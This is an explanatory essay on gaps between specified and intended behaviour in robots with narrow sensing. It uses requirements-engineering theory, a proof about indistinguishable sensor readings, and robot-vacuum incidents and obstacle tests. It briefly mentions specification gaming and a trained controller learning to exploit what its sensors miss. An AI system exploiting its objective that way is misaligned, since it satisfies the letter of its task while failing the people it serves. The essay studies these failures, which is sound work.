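# Gaps between specified and intended behaviour in deployed robots with narrow sensing

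## What a robot is told to do and what its makers want

The simplest kind of robot vacuum cleaner drives forward with its brush turning until something presses its bumper. Then it backs up, turns by some angle and drives on, and after an hour it has passed over most of the room. Its makers want a clean floor and an unharmed household, but neither appears in its rules, which concern a switch behind the bumper, two wheels, a brush and a battery. The makers are counting on a machine that follows these rules to clean the floor without harming the household in most ordinary rooms.

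A robot vacuum, security robot, delivery robot or driverless taxi can do damage while following its instructions exactly. The cause is a gap between the behaviour its designers specified and the behaviour they intended. In a robot with few sensors, part of that gap consists of facts the robot cannot detect. Software engineers have written about this problem for decades, and AI safety researchers took it up later, using their own terms.

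A service robot does useful work for people or equipment outside industrial automation. Examples include vacuums, hospital couriers and the trolleys that carry plates around restaurants. A sensor turns a physical fact into a signal. A vacuum's bumper switch, for example, registers only that something is pushing on the bumper. The controller is the program that receives sensor signals and sends commands to the motors. An objective is a goal or score that a controller works towards. A bump-and-turn vacuum doesn't really have one, since its controller has no measure of cleanliness. A more expensive model that maps the flat and plans the route covering the most floor per charge does have an objective, but it is coverage rather than cleanliness.

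### Wishes, blueprint and behaviour

In September 2018, Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini of the AI company DeepMind published a post that sorted the technical problems of AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance (Vika, 2018, *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*). They distinguished three kinds of specification, and Analytics India Magazine's *DeepMind Research Shows How To Build Safe AI Systems* reports their short label for each. The ideal specification is the designers' "wishes", the design specification is the "blueprint" they use to build the system, and the revealed specification is the "behaviour" that results. *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* defines the revealed specification more exactly as the objective that an observer could recover from watching the system act.

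For the vacuum, the ideal specification includes a clean floor, nothing broken and nobody hurt, plus many wishes that no one wrote down, such as not disturbing a half-finished jigsaw on the rug. LawAI's *The governance misspecification problem*, which applies the same scheme to legal rules, calls the ideal specification hypothetical. That seems right, because nobody could write it out in full.

The design specification is everything the makers actually built in, including the bumper rule, the turning angle, the brush speed, the battery level at which the machine stops, and the order in which these override one another. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) also counts the training environment and the learning algorithm as part of the specification when a system learns from rewards. In machine learning, the design specification usually contains a stand-in for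 the real goal. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning* gives the example of a language model whose objective is to predict the next word of a text, although its designers want sensible replies.

The specification an observer would infer from a robot's behaviour depends on where the observer watches it. A robot vacuum may run the same program in a bare room and in a child's bedroom. In the bare room, an observer would conclude that it is meant to clean the floor. In the bedroom, the same observer might conclude that it is meant to suck up whatever fits under its bumper and back away from the rest.

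Kenton and colleagues use the word misspecification for a designer's mistake that opens a gap between the ideal and the design specification. But a gap can be harmless, as when the vacuum's rules leave out the ceiling, which it can't reach. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that whether an omission is dangerous depends on the task, the surroundings and the actions open to the system, so a difference between the specified and intended objectives does not by itself establish a defect with consequences. Two objectives can differ and still favour the same action in every situation that comes up.

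The three levels don't separately account for what a robot can and can't sense, which is a serious omission for robots with poor sensors. Suppose the vacuum picks up an earring. If its makers wrote only the bumper rules, the fault lies between the ideal and the design specification, because they never built in their wish that it leave jewellery alone. If they had also written "do not pick up jewellery", but the vacuum had no means of telling an earring from a crumb, it would still pick up the earring. The fault would then lie between design and behaviour, alongside ordinary software bugs, even though the added line had no effect on what the vacuum did.

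### The assumptions in between

Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that works out what a system has to achieve before it is built, does have such a place. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set out the framework in a 1997 paper, "Four dark corners of requirements engineering". Zave sums up the framework by saying that the environment is the only thing that matters for requirements.

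*The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) distinguishes the machine, which for Jackson's purposes is a computer with its program, from the environment, the part of the world in which people will notice and judge the machine's effects. The two interact only through shared phenomena, which are events and states that belong to both. The closing of the bumper switch is a shared event, but an earring dropping onto the carpet is not, because it leaves no trace in the controller.

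A requirement, *R*, is a condition on the environment that the customer wants to be true. An environment assertion, *E*, is a condition that holds whatever the machine does. A specification, *S*, is narrower than the word suggests in ordinary use: it may speak only of shared phenomena, so that a programmer can build the machine from it without knowing anything else about the world. The three must stand in this relation:

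$$E, S \vdash R$$

The symbol in the middle means that *R* follows logically from *E* and *S*, without any other facts about the world. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023) teach the expression as the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, and van Lamsweerde calls the deduction a satisfaction argument in *From Worlds to Machines*.

Jackson's example is a lift. Passengers require that the car stop at the floor, but the controller has no access to the car's position. It has only a motor switch and a sensor that comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor. The program therefore relies on an assertion about the machinery, that the car coasts up another 8 inches after the motor stops. If the program cuts the motor when the sensor comes on, the car stops a quarter of an inch short of the floor, which is close enough. If brake wear lengthened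 the coast to 12 inches, the same program would still meet its specification, but the car would stop nearly four inches above the floor.

The vacuum's satisfaction argument takes a few lines to write out.

- *R*: after a run the floor is free of dirt, and nothing else in the room has come to harm.
- *S*: while the battery lasts, drive forward with the brush on; whenever the bumper switch closes, stop, back up and turn.
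- *E*, part one: driving in this pattern sooner or later takes the brush over every open patch of floor.
- *E*, part two: whatever lies on the floor is dirt or furniture. Dirt passes under the bumper, and nobody wants it back. Furniture closes the switch and survives the nudge.

If an object in the vacuum's path is furniture, the switch closes and the robot backs away without damaging it. If the object is dirt, it slips under the bumper and the brush removes it. The driving pattern brings the robot to every open patch of floor, so *R* follows.

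Then an earring lands on the carpet. It is neither dirt nor furniture. The switch stays open, the brush turns, and the earring goes into the bin. The machine has satisfied every clause of *S*, and an engineer who compared the code with *S* line by line would find nothing to correct. The deduction is still valid, but its premise that everything on the floor is dirt or furniture is false in this room, so it does not guarantee *R* here. If the premise is corrected to "dirt, furniture, or some small thing that somebody wants to keep", *R* no longer follows from *E* and *S*. Reported accidents with pet waste and with a sleeping woman's hair have the same form.

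An aviation incident that van Lamsweerde takes from Jackson's work may show the same gap between what a system is told to do and what its makers want. An Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in the rain, and its braking logic may have rested on the assumption that the wheels turn if and only if the aircraft is moving along the runway. On a film of water, an aircraft can move fast while its wheels hardly turn.

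The vacuum's makers could change the assumption instead of the machine by printing a line in the manual that asks owners to pick up small objects before each run. Van Lamsweerde calls this kind of assumption an expectation, meaning that it prescribes how some part of the world should behave but the machine cannot enforce it. Expectations are easy to add, which is presumably why manuals contain so many, but they are false whenever an owner doesn't follow them.

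*R* itself is also imperfect, because what people write down only approximates what they want. In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) distinguish the requirement gap, between stakeholders' intent and the recorded requirements, from the model gap, between the assumed environment and the real one. Closing one does not necessarily help with the other. If the makers scatter earrings over their test room, they narrow the model gap, but under the requirement "leave no objects on the floor", an earring in the vacuum's bin still counts as a success. If they add "spare valuables" to the requirement but keep testing in bare rooms, the vacuum still passes.

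A mathematical proof that the program meets its stated requirements under its stated assumptions closes neither gap. Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open, changing world, no procedure can generally certify that either gap is closed. Part of their reason is that people find it easier to judge concrete behaviour than to state the rule behind it. For example, people don't think to write a rule against vacuuming up earrings until a robot vacuum has done it. Krentsel and colleagues are writing about software made by AI coding agents, but their argument largely applies to household robots too, since a family's floor is also an open, changing environment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the engineering term "validation" for checking that a specification meets the needs of the user, the developer or society, a check the vacuum could fail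 even if its code passed every inspection.

### Three kinds of failure

Bad specification is only one possible explanation when a robot does harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that an observed failure must be traced to specification, learning, execution or some interaction of these before anyone blames the objective. For robots with few sensors, a slightly different division is more useful.

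In a *rule failure*, the robot's rules are wrong for their purpose. Suppose the vacuum has a clock, but its rule is to start cleaning whenever its battery is full. It may start at three in the morning because the rule doesn't use the clock.

In an *execution failure*, the rules were right but the robot did not follow them, for example because a programming error made it turn the wrong way or grit jammed the switch. Jackson places the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine in this category, attributing its failures to fairly straightforward programming errors, and distinguishes it from systems whose software met its specification but still gave disastrous results. When engineers train a controller instead of writing it by hand, execution failures also include training that did not produce the behaviour the rules called for.

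In a *sensing failure*, the rules are right but the sensors do not supply the information needed to follow them. A controller with only a bumper switch cannot follow the rule "Spare the earring", because the switch's signal does not identify earrings. Jackson would not call this rule a specification, because it refers to something outside the shared phenomena. In his lift example, a customer asks that the lift cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. This is easy to state precisely, but no program can do it on ordinary lift equipment, because the controller receives nothing that identifies who pressed the button or who left.

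Most cases can be sorted by asking two questions. The first is whether the robot did what its rules prescribed, given the readings it had. If it did not, the failure was one of execution. If it did, the second question is whether different rules, working from the same readings, would have avoided the harm and still done the job. If so, the rules were at fault, and otherwise the sensors were. The different rules must still do the job because a robot vacuum could avoid harm simply by never leaving its dock.

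It isn't always clear whether a failure lies in the rules or the sensors. Van Lamsweerde describes an automatic handbrake that releases when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that the driver has pressed the accelerator. On a hot day the air conditioning also speeds up the engine, and the brake releases when nobody wants to drive off. One repair is to release the brake only if the air conditioning isn't responsible. If the controller already receives the signal needed to check this, the failure was in the rule. Another repair is to give the driver a dedicated button, which amounts to adding a sensor. The correct diagnosis depends on how the particular car is wired.

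Sensing failures arise from *narrow sensing*, which means that the robot's sensors do not register some of the facts on which the right action depends. Whether sensing is narrow depends on the task. For example, a bumper switch is adequate for avoiding table legs but far too limited for avoiding jewellery. Designers tend to replace a fact they can't measure with a signal they can, assuming that the two go together. Anything in the world that has no counterpart at the machine's interface is lost in this substitution. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the same practice in machine learning, where a measure such as accuracy on a dataset replaces a quality, such as robustness, that no one can observe directly.

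*Fixed priorities* are a ranking of rules or goals that designers set before release and that the robot cannot revise when circumstances change. In the vacuum, the bumper rule overrides driving forward, and the low-battery rule overrides both. Written requirements often don't specify this ranking. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a strict limit on response time that conflicts with a requirement to encrypt every request, with no indication of which takes priority. The robot will still do something when two rules conflict, so the code ends up containing a ranking, either because somebody chose it or because one line happened to come before another. A ranking that works in all ordinary conditions may be wrong in rare ones, which causes rule failures. If the robot also has no sensor that detects those rare conditions, the ranking causes sensing failures too.

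A *negative side effect* is harm that a system causes, while carrying out a task, to something not mentioned in the task description. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, give the example of a self-driving car that drives through a puddle at full speed, which is optimal for travel time, and soaks people on the pavement. The term covers such harm whatever its cause, so it applies across the three kinds of failure. It is also broader than specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define as behaviour that satisfies an objective's literal wording without achieving the intended outcome. The car causes a negative side effect even though it achieves the intended outcome of getting its passenger to the destination.

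Many side effects don't interfere with a robot's task, and Saisubramanian and colleagues note that these are the hard ones to identify at design time. A vacuum that has sucked up an earring finishes its run normally and reports no error. Better sensors alone would not solve this problem, because a robot may detect that it has scratched a wall but have no information that scratches are bad.

A good objective can still produce side effects. Self-driving cars on trial in Boston were instructed not to run into obstacles, and they stopped in front of seagulls that would not move. The cars' users did want them to avoid collisions, but the cars lacked the information that edging forward can startle a bird into leaving. Their engineers later added this information. By the two questions above, this was a rule failure, though reading the rules would probably not have revealed it.

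## When different situations give the same sensor reading

The Boston engineers could stop their cars from waiting behind seagulls by adding a fact about birds, because the cars already detected the birds. But adding a fact would not have saved the earring, because a program that receives the same signal for an earring as for a crumb sends the same commands to the motors.

### Dark rugs and staircases

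iRobot's Roomba, a robot vacuum introduced in 2002, must not drive off the top of a staircase. The Verge's *Need to trap a Roomba?* (2021) describes a video, shared on Twitter by the IBM researcher Dmitry Krotov, in which this precaution traps a Roomba inside a rectangle in a rug's pattern. The robot turns back at every line as if it had met a wall. Other owners had posted the same complaint, one of them about a robot called Robby that mistook a rug for a cliff.

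Ben Kehoe, a research scientist at iRobot, explained the cause in reply to the video. The robot looks for drops with an LED and a photodiode, which detects light. If light from the LED comes back, there is floor underneath. If not, the controller treats the place as a cliff. Black carpet reflects almost no light, so it produces the same reading as empty air.

The top of a staircase and a black stripe are therefore *indistinguishable situations* for this robot, two states of the world that give it the same sensor readings. Its owners want it to stop at the first and drive over the second. iRobot had to pick one response for both and picked stopping, which seems right, since a fall can wreck the machine and an uncleaned rug is a minor problem.

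In the forum thread *Cliff sensor confused by outlines on area rug*, the owner of a vacuum from another company, Wyze, reports getting round the same problem by sticking white laminated paper over all four cliff sensors. The robot then cleaned the whole downstairs without a false alarm. White paper always reflects the light, so the controller now receives "floor" everywhere, including at the top of a staircase. Presumably nothing on that storey leads down. If so, the owner has supplied an environment assertion, "there are no drops here", which is true in that house but which Wyze could not have built into every machine. According to a Wyze explanation quoted in the thread, the company doesn't let owners disable the sensors because many homes need them.

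According to *Need to trap a Roomba?*, Kehoe wrote that newer Roombas don't have the problem, but that iRobot took years to find a sensor that worked on dark carpet and was cheap enough. Until then, the company's programmers could only choose which of the two mistakes the robot would make.

### Why no rule can fix it

The rug problem is an example of a general limit with a short proof. Let $w$ be a state of the world, $h(w)$ the robot's sensor reading in that state, and $A(w)$ the set of actions its designers would accept there. A controller without memory is a function $\pi$ that assigns an action to each reading. It behaves as intended in $w$ if $\pi(h(w))$ is in $A(w)$.

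Take two states that give the same reading and have no acceptable action in common:

$$h(w_1) = h(w_2), \qquad A(w_1) \cap A(w_2) = \emptyset$$

No controller of this kind behaves as intended in both states. Because the readings are equal, $\pi$ assigns the same action $a$ to both states. For the controller to behave as intended in both, $a$ would have to belong to both $A(w_1)$ and $A(w_2)$, but no action does.

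The proof does not depend on how $\pi$ works or where it came from, so better code or more training cannot change the limit. It holds for both hand-written rules and trained neural networks, although a trained controller may also learn to exploit what its sensors miss.

Acting at random doesn't remove the problem either. Let $p_1$ be the chance that a random controller acts acceptably at the stairs, and $p_2$ the chance that it acts acceptably on the rug. No action is acceptable in both places, so $p_1 + p_2 \le 1$. The robot therefore does the wrong thing half the time or more in at least one of them.

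Often many states give the same reading, and then at least one action must be acceptable in all of them. It isn't enough for each pair of states to share an acceptable action. If the robot may slow down or stop in one state, stop or turn in a second, and turn or slow down in a third, any two states share an acceptable action, but no action is acceptable in all three.

Designers can avoid the limit by lowering their standards. If iRobot counts an uncleaned rug as acceptable, then stopping is acceptable both on the rug and at the stairs, and the robot in Krotov's video is behaving as intended. Many robots depend on an action like this, which does little harm in most situations they meet.

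### What memory and extra sensors change

*Toward a language-theoretic foundation for planning and filtering* (Saberifar, Ghasemlou and colleagues, 2018) gives a small model of a Roomba-like robot that follows walls and avoids holes. The robot has two one-bit sensors, one for a wall on the left and one for a cliff below, so there are only four possible readings. Every situation in a house has to produce one of those four, and an earring, a crumb and a bare floorboard all produce "no wall, no cliff".

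Saberifar and colleagues describe a robot's interaction with its surroundings as an alternating sequence of actions and observations. A controller with memory can base its next action on the whole sequence so far. One bump doesn't tell a vacuum whether it has hit a chair leg or a wall, but a bump, a turn and another bump a little further along make a wall more likely. A robot with two bits of sensing has four possible readings, so even ten readings can form $4^{10}$ sequences, or just over a million.

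The proof still holds if $h(w)$ stands for everything the robot has sensed and done so far, rather than just its latest reading. So memory helps only when the robot's history differs between the two situations. An earring on the carpet makes no difference to that history until the brush reaches it. Some Roombas have a dirt sensor, which Explain that Stuff, drawing on iRobot's patents, describes as a crystal that gives off a small electrical impulse whenever something strikes it. Many impulses in a short time apparently make the robot go back over the same patch more slowly. But grit strikes the crystal too, and by the time an earring does, the robot has already picked it up.

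Memory also lets a robot test an object by pushing it gently, recording whether it gives way, and choosing the next move accordingly. This works well for a curtain, but if the object smears, the push itself does the harm. A signal that distinguishes two situations is therefore useful only if it arrives while the robot still has an acceptable action left.

An extra sensor adds a second reading, $g(w)$, to the first. The robot can then distinguish the two states if $g(w_1)$ differs from $g(w_2)$; otherwise the sensor doesn't help it tell them apart. A controller can always ignore the extra reading, so in principle it can't hurt, but in practice designers build rules on it, and those rules can be bad.

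Saberifar and colleagues instead ask what a robot can lose and still do its task. They imagine debris stuck to a sensor on a distant planet, and a factory that receives a different sensor from the one in its successful prototype. They call a hardware change *destructive* if it makes a previously achievable task impossible, for example by merging two readings that the robot needed to tell apart. They give procedures for checking whether a particular change is destructive. They also prove that it is NP-hard to find a harmless simplification that is, in a certain sense, as large as possible, which means no known method is fast in every case.

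So an engineer can check whether a given cheap sensor is good enough, but may have no quick way to find the crudest sensor that would be. The check also depends on a model of the surroundings. If the model omits black rugs, the LED and photodiode pass the check.

### An invented example

The proof divides actions into acceptable and unacceptable, but a company designing a robot vacuum has to weigh how bad each outcome is and how often it happens. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a family's dog sometimes makes a mess on the patch of floor by the back door. The vacuum comes to that patch once in every run, and the mess is there in 0.2% of runs. Driving through the mess does 300 units of harm, skipping the patch when it is clean does 1, and skipping it when the mess is there does none.

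A robot that can't detect the mess can follow one of two simple rules. If it always drives on, it receives a penalty of 300 in the 0.2% of runs where there is a mess, an average of 0.6 per run. If it always skips the patch, it receives a penalty of 1 in the other 99.8%, an average of 0.998 per run. Choosing randomly between the two gives an average penalty somewhere in between. The best rule for this robot is therefore to always drive on, which means driving through the mess whenever there is one.

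Now add a camera that detects the mess in 95% of the runs in which it is there and raises a false alarm in 2% of the runs in which it isn't. The robot skips the patch when the alarm goes off and otherwise cleans it. Its average cost per run is

$$0.002 \times 0.05 \times 300 \;+\; 0.998 \times 0.02 \times 1 \;=\; 0.030 + 0.020 \;\approx\; 0.05$$

That is a twelfth of the cost of the best blind rule. The last row of the table shows results for the same camera at a more sensitive setting, with 99% detection and 10% false alarms.

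| Rule | Cost of driving through the mess | Cost of skipping a clean patch | Total per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always drive on | 0.600 | 0 | 0.600 |
| Always skip the patch | 0 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Camera, 95% detection, 2% false alarms | 0.030 | 0.020 | 0.050 |
| Camera, 99% detection, 10% false alarms | 0.006 | 0.100 | 0.106 |

The more sensitive setting prevents four out of five of the remaining accidents but doubles the total cost, because the robot leaves a clean patch unswept in one run out of ten. Even at the less sensitive setting, about ten alarms in eleven are false. The robot should still obey them, because driving on with a 9% chance of a mess has an expected cost of about 26.

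Which blind rule is better depends on how often the mess occurs. Always driving on has the lower average penalty only if the mess is there in fewer than one run in 301. A family with a new puppy probably has a mess more often than that and would do better with a robot that never cleans by the back door. A maker that ships one fixed rule to every household chooses the wrong rule for some of them. It also chooses wrongly for some if it has misjudged the penalty for driving through the mess. If the family set that penalty at 1,000, always driving on would average 2 a run, and skipping the patch would be better.

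Rare failures add up across many robots. At one run a day, a robot without the camera drives through a mess every 500 days on average, and a robot with the camera does so about once in 27 years. A million such robots would have 2,000 accidents a day without the camera and 100 with it.

A detection rate of 95% can also mean two different things. The camera might have a 5% chance of missing any mess, whatever the mess is like. Or it might detect every firm brown pile on pale tiles but miss every flat wet patch on a patterned rug, with such patches making up 5% of all messes. In the second case, the camera still can't distinguish the wet patch from the clean rug, so the proof applies in full to those two situations.

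### The Changwon accident

In early 2015, a 52-year-old woman in Changwon, South Korea, was napping on her floor when her robot vacuum sucked up her hair. She told the broadcaster MBC that she looked for the power switch but the machine kept running, according to CBS News' *Woman rescued from vacuum-bot attack* (2015). She called the emergency services, and four firefighters came to free her. One of them said that so much hair had gone in that they could not take the machine apart without proper equipment. She lost some hair but was not seriously injured.

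A simple robot vacuum has no step that sorts what it meets into dust and other things, so it can't mistake hair for dust. Its turning brush pulls in whatever is light and loose enough. CBS News nevertheless wrote that the machine mistook the woman's hair for filth, and The Irish Times' *South Korean woman's hair 'eaten' by robot vacuum cleaner* described the vacuum as "apparently mistaking it for dust". Neither article attributes this explanation to anyone who had examined the vacuum. Crowe (2015), in *Fire Department Rescues Woman Attacked by Robot Vacuum*, comes closer to the mechanism by remarking that these machines apparently can't tell dirt from hair still attached to a head.

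It is also unclear what the machine was. Crowe's article originally called it a Roomba but now opens with a correction, after iRobot said the vacuum was not one of its models. None of the three reports names another maker, so its sensors are unknown and any diagnosis has to be tentative.

Until the brush caught the hair, this was most likely a sensing failure. People buy vacuums to remove loose hair, and the ends of a sleeping person's hair lie on the floor in the same way. A bumper won't distinguish them, and a photodiode pointed at the floor probably won't either. The failure after that is harder to classify. Crowe reports that the vacuum ran for more than a minute after it latched on. A brush with a person attached to it is harder to turn than one full of fluff, so the motor would normally draw more current. If the controller received any measure of that load, the lack of a rule to cut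 the motor was a rule failure, since such a rule would have shortened the accident. If the controller received no such measure, this was still a sensing failure.

The machine presumably seemed safe because nobody was expected to lie on the floor while it ran. That assumption can fail in everyday use in a typical South Korean home. According to CBS News, middle-aged and elderly people there often prefer to rest on the hard floor, and Western beds became widely available only in the 1990s.

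### Pet waste and the Roomba j7+

ABC13's *Man shares horrifying tale after Roomba vacuum tracks poop across home* (August 2016) describes what happened to Jesse Newton's family in Arkansas. Their Roomba started at 1:30 every morning, and one night their puppy defecated on the floor some time after midnight. The robot did not detect the mess and could not pick it up, as Splinter explains, so it drove into it and spread it wherever it went. Newton drew a plan of the result and advised other owners to stop the machine at once if the same thing happened to them.

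The damage was so extensive because the driving pattern worked as designed and took the dirty brush over every open patch of floor. A robot with worse coverage would have dirtied less of the house. The sensor readings stayed normal after the first contact, so no rule ended the run.

An iRobot spokesman said the company saw this "a lot" and generally told people not to schedule runs if they had dogs that might make such a mess, according to Gizmodo. This is another expectation in van Lamsweerde's sense, and owners who meet it lose most of what they paid for, which is a vacuum that runs while the household is asleep or out.

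iRobot then looked for a sensor that would separate the two situations. It first tried sensors for pressure and for odour, and neither worked, as the company's co-founder and chief executive Colin Angle recounted in Apartment Therapy's *Good News*. The likely reasons are easy to guess. A pressure sensor needs contact, and by then the robot has already made the smear. A smell drifts through a room and lingers, so it is a poor guide to which patch of floor to avoid.

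The next attempt used a camera and image recognition. To teach the program what pet waste looks like, iRobot assembled a library of photographs. Some showed real waste, and employees with pets contributed pictures taken from several angles. Others showed imitations, including Play-Doh models and, according to DesignTAXI, realistic joke-shop waste bought online. Popular Science's *The newest Roomba is finally smart enough to avoid pet poop* quotes an interview in which Angle put the number of Play-Doh models at "many, many thousands".

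The result was the Roomba j7+, which went on sale that September from $849 (iRobot, 2021). The robot uses a front camera to look for cords and pet waste, and steers around them. It also sends a photograph of an obstacle to the owner's phone, and the owner can tell it to keep away or to clean around the obstacle. The owner then serves as an additional sensor, as people do in some planning methods for incomplete objectives, but only for obstacles the camera has already detected.

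iRobot's guarantee for the j7+ is narrower than its publicity suggests. The company's announcement calls the robot "guaranteed to detect and maneuver around" a puppy's mess in the hallway. *Introducing our promise to you & your pets* offers a free replacement if the robot fails to avoid pet waste. The full European terms cover only solid waste from cats and dogs, for one year, and exclude hairballs, vomit, and any damage to carpets or floors. When iRobot (2021) taught the j7 to recognise socks, shoes and Christmas trees that November, the promise was still limited to solid cat or dog waste.

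The ideal specification is that the vacuum should never spread anything foul around the house, but iRobot was willing to offer a money-backed guarantee only for solid waste. This doesn't prove that the camera fails on liquid waste. A company may exclude a case because the robot handles it badly, because nobody has measured the robot's performance, or because claims would be hard to check.

An early independent test also used only solid waste. For Reviewed's *These two robot vacs claim to avoid dog poop*, testers made imitation waste from brownie mix, chunky peanut butter, powdered sugar and milk, laid it out as a maze on a bare conference table, and ran the j7+ and a Samsung rival through it several times from different starting points. The j7+ touched nothing, and the Samsung nudged one pile and backed off. The testers had considered a runnier mix but decided against it because it might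 short-circuit the machines. The bare table was also about the easiest background for a camera, and using imitation waste favoured a robot trained partly on imitations.

### Obstacle tests in 2025 and 2026

Later tests put the obstacles in a room more like a living room. *Obstacle Avoidance*, by Lanctot, describes the method used by the product-testing site RTINGS. Carpet covers half of the test room. Each half contains a pair of shoes, a flat sock, a cable and a small pile of fake pet waste, and a steel pet bowl stands by the door. The testers run each vacuum three times and score the worst run. If the vacuum touches the waste at all, they count it as a failure that needs a person to step in.

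The score combines how many objects the robot avoided with how often someone had to intervene, and only 4% of it depends on always avoiding the waste. If the percentages convert to points proportionally, a vacuum that avoided everything except the two piles of waste would still earn about three quarters of the points. An owner with an untrained puppy would therefore need the comments as well as the score.

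The j7+ did well on this course, and the *iRobot Roomba j7+ Robot Vacuum Review* (2021, July 2025 version) gives it 8.4 out of ten for obstacle handling. It consistently avoided the fake waste and was slightly less reliable on carpet than on bare floor. It also kept so far from obstacles that it left some floor around them dirty. The competing eufy E20, which measures distances with a laser, goes much closer, so it cleans more of the floor but occasionally hits things or gets stuck.

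Vacuum Wars (2025), a review site that earns commission on sales, tested the Roborock Saros 10R robot vacuum on a course of solid fake waste, toys, cloth and cords, then on all of them mixed together. It avoided all 24 objects, the first perfect score the site had recorded. The testers had set its obstacle sensitivity to the maximum, and they still advise people with busy households to tidy up first. Vacuum Wars reports that an Ecovacs model avoided 23 of 24 objects on a later course.

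CNET's laboratory got much worse results from a broader selection of machines. It rebuilt its tests in late 2025, and Techwalla's *How Robot Vacuums Are Tested* summarises the results for 24 models. The laboratory tested each robot three times on six items: a lamp cord, a pet toy, a sock, and fake waste in the middle of the room, in a corner and in one intermediate position. Seven of the 24 models avoided none of the items, including the 3i S10 Ultra, whose maker had claimed "perfect obstacle avoidance" for it. No model avoided more than five. The SwitchBot S20 avoided five but still got fake waste wrapped around a wheel.

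CNET also measured how much sand each robot picked up, and in general the strongest cleaners were the worst at avoiding objects. But the models for which Techwalla gives both figures don't consistently follow this pattern.

| Model | Obstacles avoided, of six | Average sand pickup |
|---|---|---|
| Yeedi M14 Plus | 5 | 50.03% |
| Dreame D10S Ultra | 4 | 62.32% |
| Mova V50 Ultra Complete | 3 | 65.14% |
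| Dreame X50 Ultra | 3 | 58.64% |

There are good reasons to expect some trade-off between cleaning well and avoiding obstacles, although a vacuum can be bad at both. The Eureka J15 Pro Ultra avoided none of the obstacles and had the lowest cleaning score. Adrian Dunkley, an AI researcher quoted by CNET, says that strong suction and fast movement leave less time to check for obstacles, and that developers deliberately relax their avoidance thresholds to pick up more dirt. The two camera settings in the invented example involve the same choice. The corner test also illustrates the trade-off, because a robot that stays clear of waste in a corner can't clean the corner.

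Results also depend on the obstacle course. The Dreame X50 Ultra avoided only half of CNET's obstacles, while RTINGS recommends it for cluttered homes. Half of CNET's obstacles are fake waste, compared with two of RTINGS's nine. All of these courses use solid imitations, so there is little data on how the robots behave around liquid waste, which iRobot's guarantee excludes.

Newer sensors also have blind spots. A laser rangefinder times the return of a light pulse, and a floor-length mirror can return the same pulse as an open doorway with a room behind it. Jakab, in *Household Adaptability*, reports that some vacuums drive into mirrors for this reason. Some newer models add a camera to identify the mirror, and makers add lamps because cameras work badly in the dark. Jakab also lists as hazards rug tassels, which wind around the brush, and the thin sloping legs of a coat rack, which can lift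 a robot's wheels off the ground. Sophisticated sensors don't guarantee a good result, and the fairly simple Roomba i4 scored very well on Jakab's test by driving slowly and carefully.

Roborock's 2026 flagship, the Saros 20, has the same hardware as the Saros 10R, which consistently avoided fake pet waste in RTINGS's tests. According to the *Roborock Saros 20 Robot Vacuum Review* (2026), the Saros 20 did not, and it often needed rescuing on carpet. The reviewers attribute the difference to software. If they are right, the Saros 10R's results show that the Saros 20 has adequate sensors for avoiding pet waste, even though it fails to do so consistently.

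The new model also makes the opposite mistake. It steered around larger debris as if it were an obstacle, so the testers had to switch off obstacle avoidance to measure how well the robot cleaned carpet. It classed dining chairs as furniture likely to trap it and cleaned around the outside of the table. Avoidance seemed largely inactive while the robot was repositioning itself, so it could bump into objects that it could have avoided with the same hardware during normal cleaning.

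## When a robot keeps to its task in an emergency

The Saros 20's fault is apparently in its software, and a security robot can fail in the same way. A robot with cameras and microphones may continue past a fight because none of its rules makes it act on what they pick up.

### A ranked list of behaviours

Many simple robots choose what to do from a ranked list. Each entry pairs a behaviour with a trigger, a condition the controller can check against its sensor readings. The controller runs the first behaviour in the list whose trigger is true, then a moment later checks again from the top. The last entry usually has a trigger that is always true, so the robot has something to do when nothing else applies. The bump-and-turn vacuum's rules form a short list of this kind, with the low-battery rule at the top and driving forward at the bottom.

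Let $x$ be the current readings, and let $T_i(x)$ be the trigger of the behaviour at rank $i$, with rank 1 at the top. The robot runs the behaviour at rank

$$k(x) = \min\{\, i : T_i(x) \text{ is true} \,\}$$

Suppose behaviour $k$ is running and something happens nearby. The robot switches to another behaviour only if the event makes $k$'s own trigger false or makes a trigger above it in the list true. Otherwise it continues with $k$, however serious the event is. This includes events that affect only triggers further down the list, because the controller stops checking when it reaches $k$.

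A high-ranked rule can suppress a lower-ranked one that matters more. Suppose the vacuum's makers add a rule that stops the brush when its motor strains, but rank it below the bumper rule. If the vacuum catches a sleeper's hair while its bumper is pressing against her head, it backs up and turns with the brush still running.

Triggers also discard information. A robot with thirty sensors can have an enormous number of different readings, but a list of four behaviours sorts them all into four groups. Two situations that set off the same trigger lead to the same behaviour even if their sensor readings differ, so the proof about indistinguishable situations applies here too. This is a rule failure, however, because a programmer can fix it by writing another trigger, without new hardware.

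A fixed order is less restrictive than it sounds. If the number of possible readings is finite, a programmer could in principle write a separate entry for each one, with whatever response seemed best. The ranking would then have no effect on what the robot did. Real lists are short because somebody has to think of every entry, and most of the missing entries are for situations nobody foresaw.

Vermaelen and Holvoet (2023), in *Safe and Robust Robot Behavior Planning via Constraint Programming*, describe a robot that carries workpieces around a demonstration factory. It has three goals: recharge if the battery is low, unload if it is carrying something, and pick something up if it is carrying nothing. The programmer ranks these goals by writing them in order of priority, with recharging first. The battery can be either "low" or "ok", and the load either "loaded" or "free".

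This order is sensible for a factory. But suppose a hospital used the same three lines for a robot carrying blood, and the battery value changed to "low" twenty metres from the operating theatre. The robot would turn round and go to its charger. The load variable has no value that means "urgent", so the delivery could not take priority over charging. Vermaelen and Holvoet's planner works out an action in advance for every valid state, but those states include only the variables that somebody chose.

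### Brooks's layers

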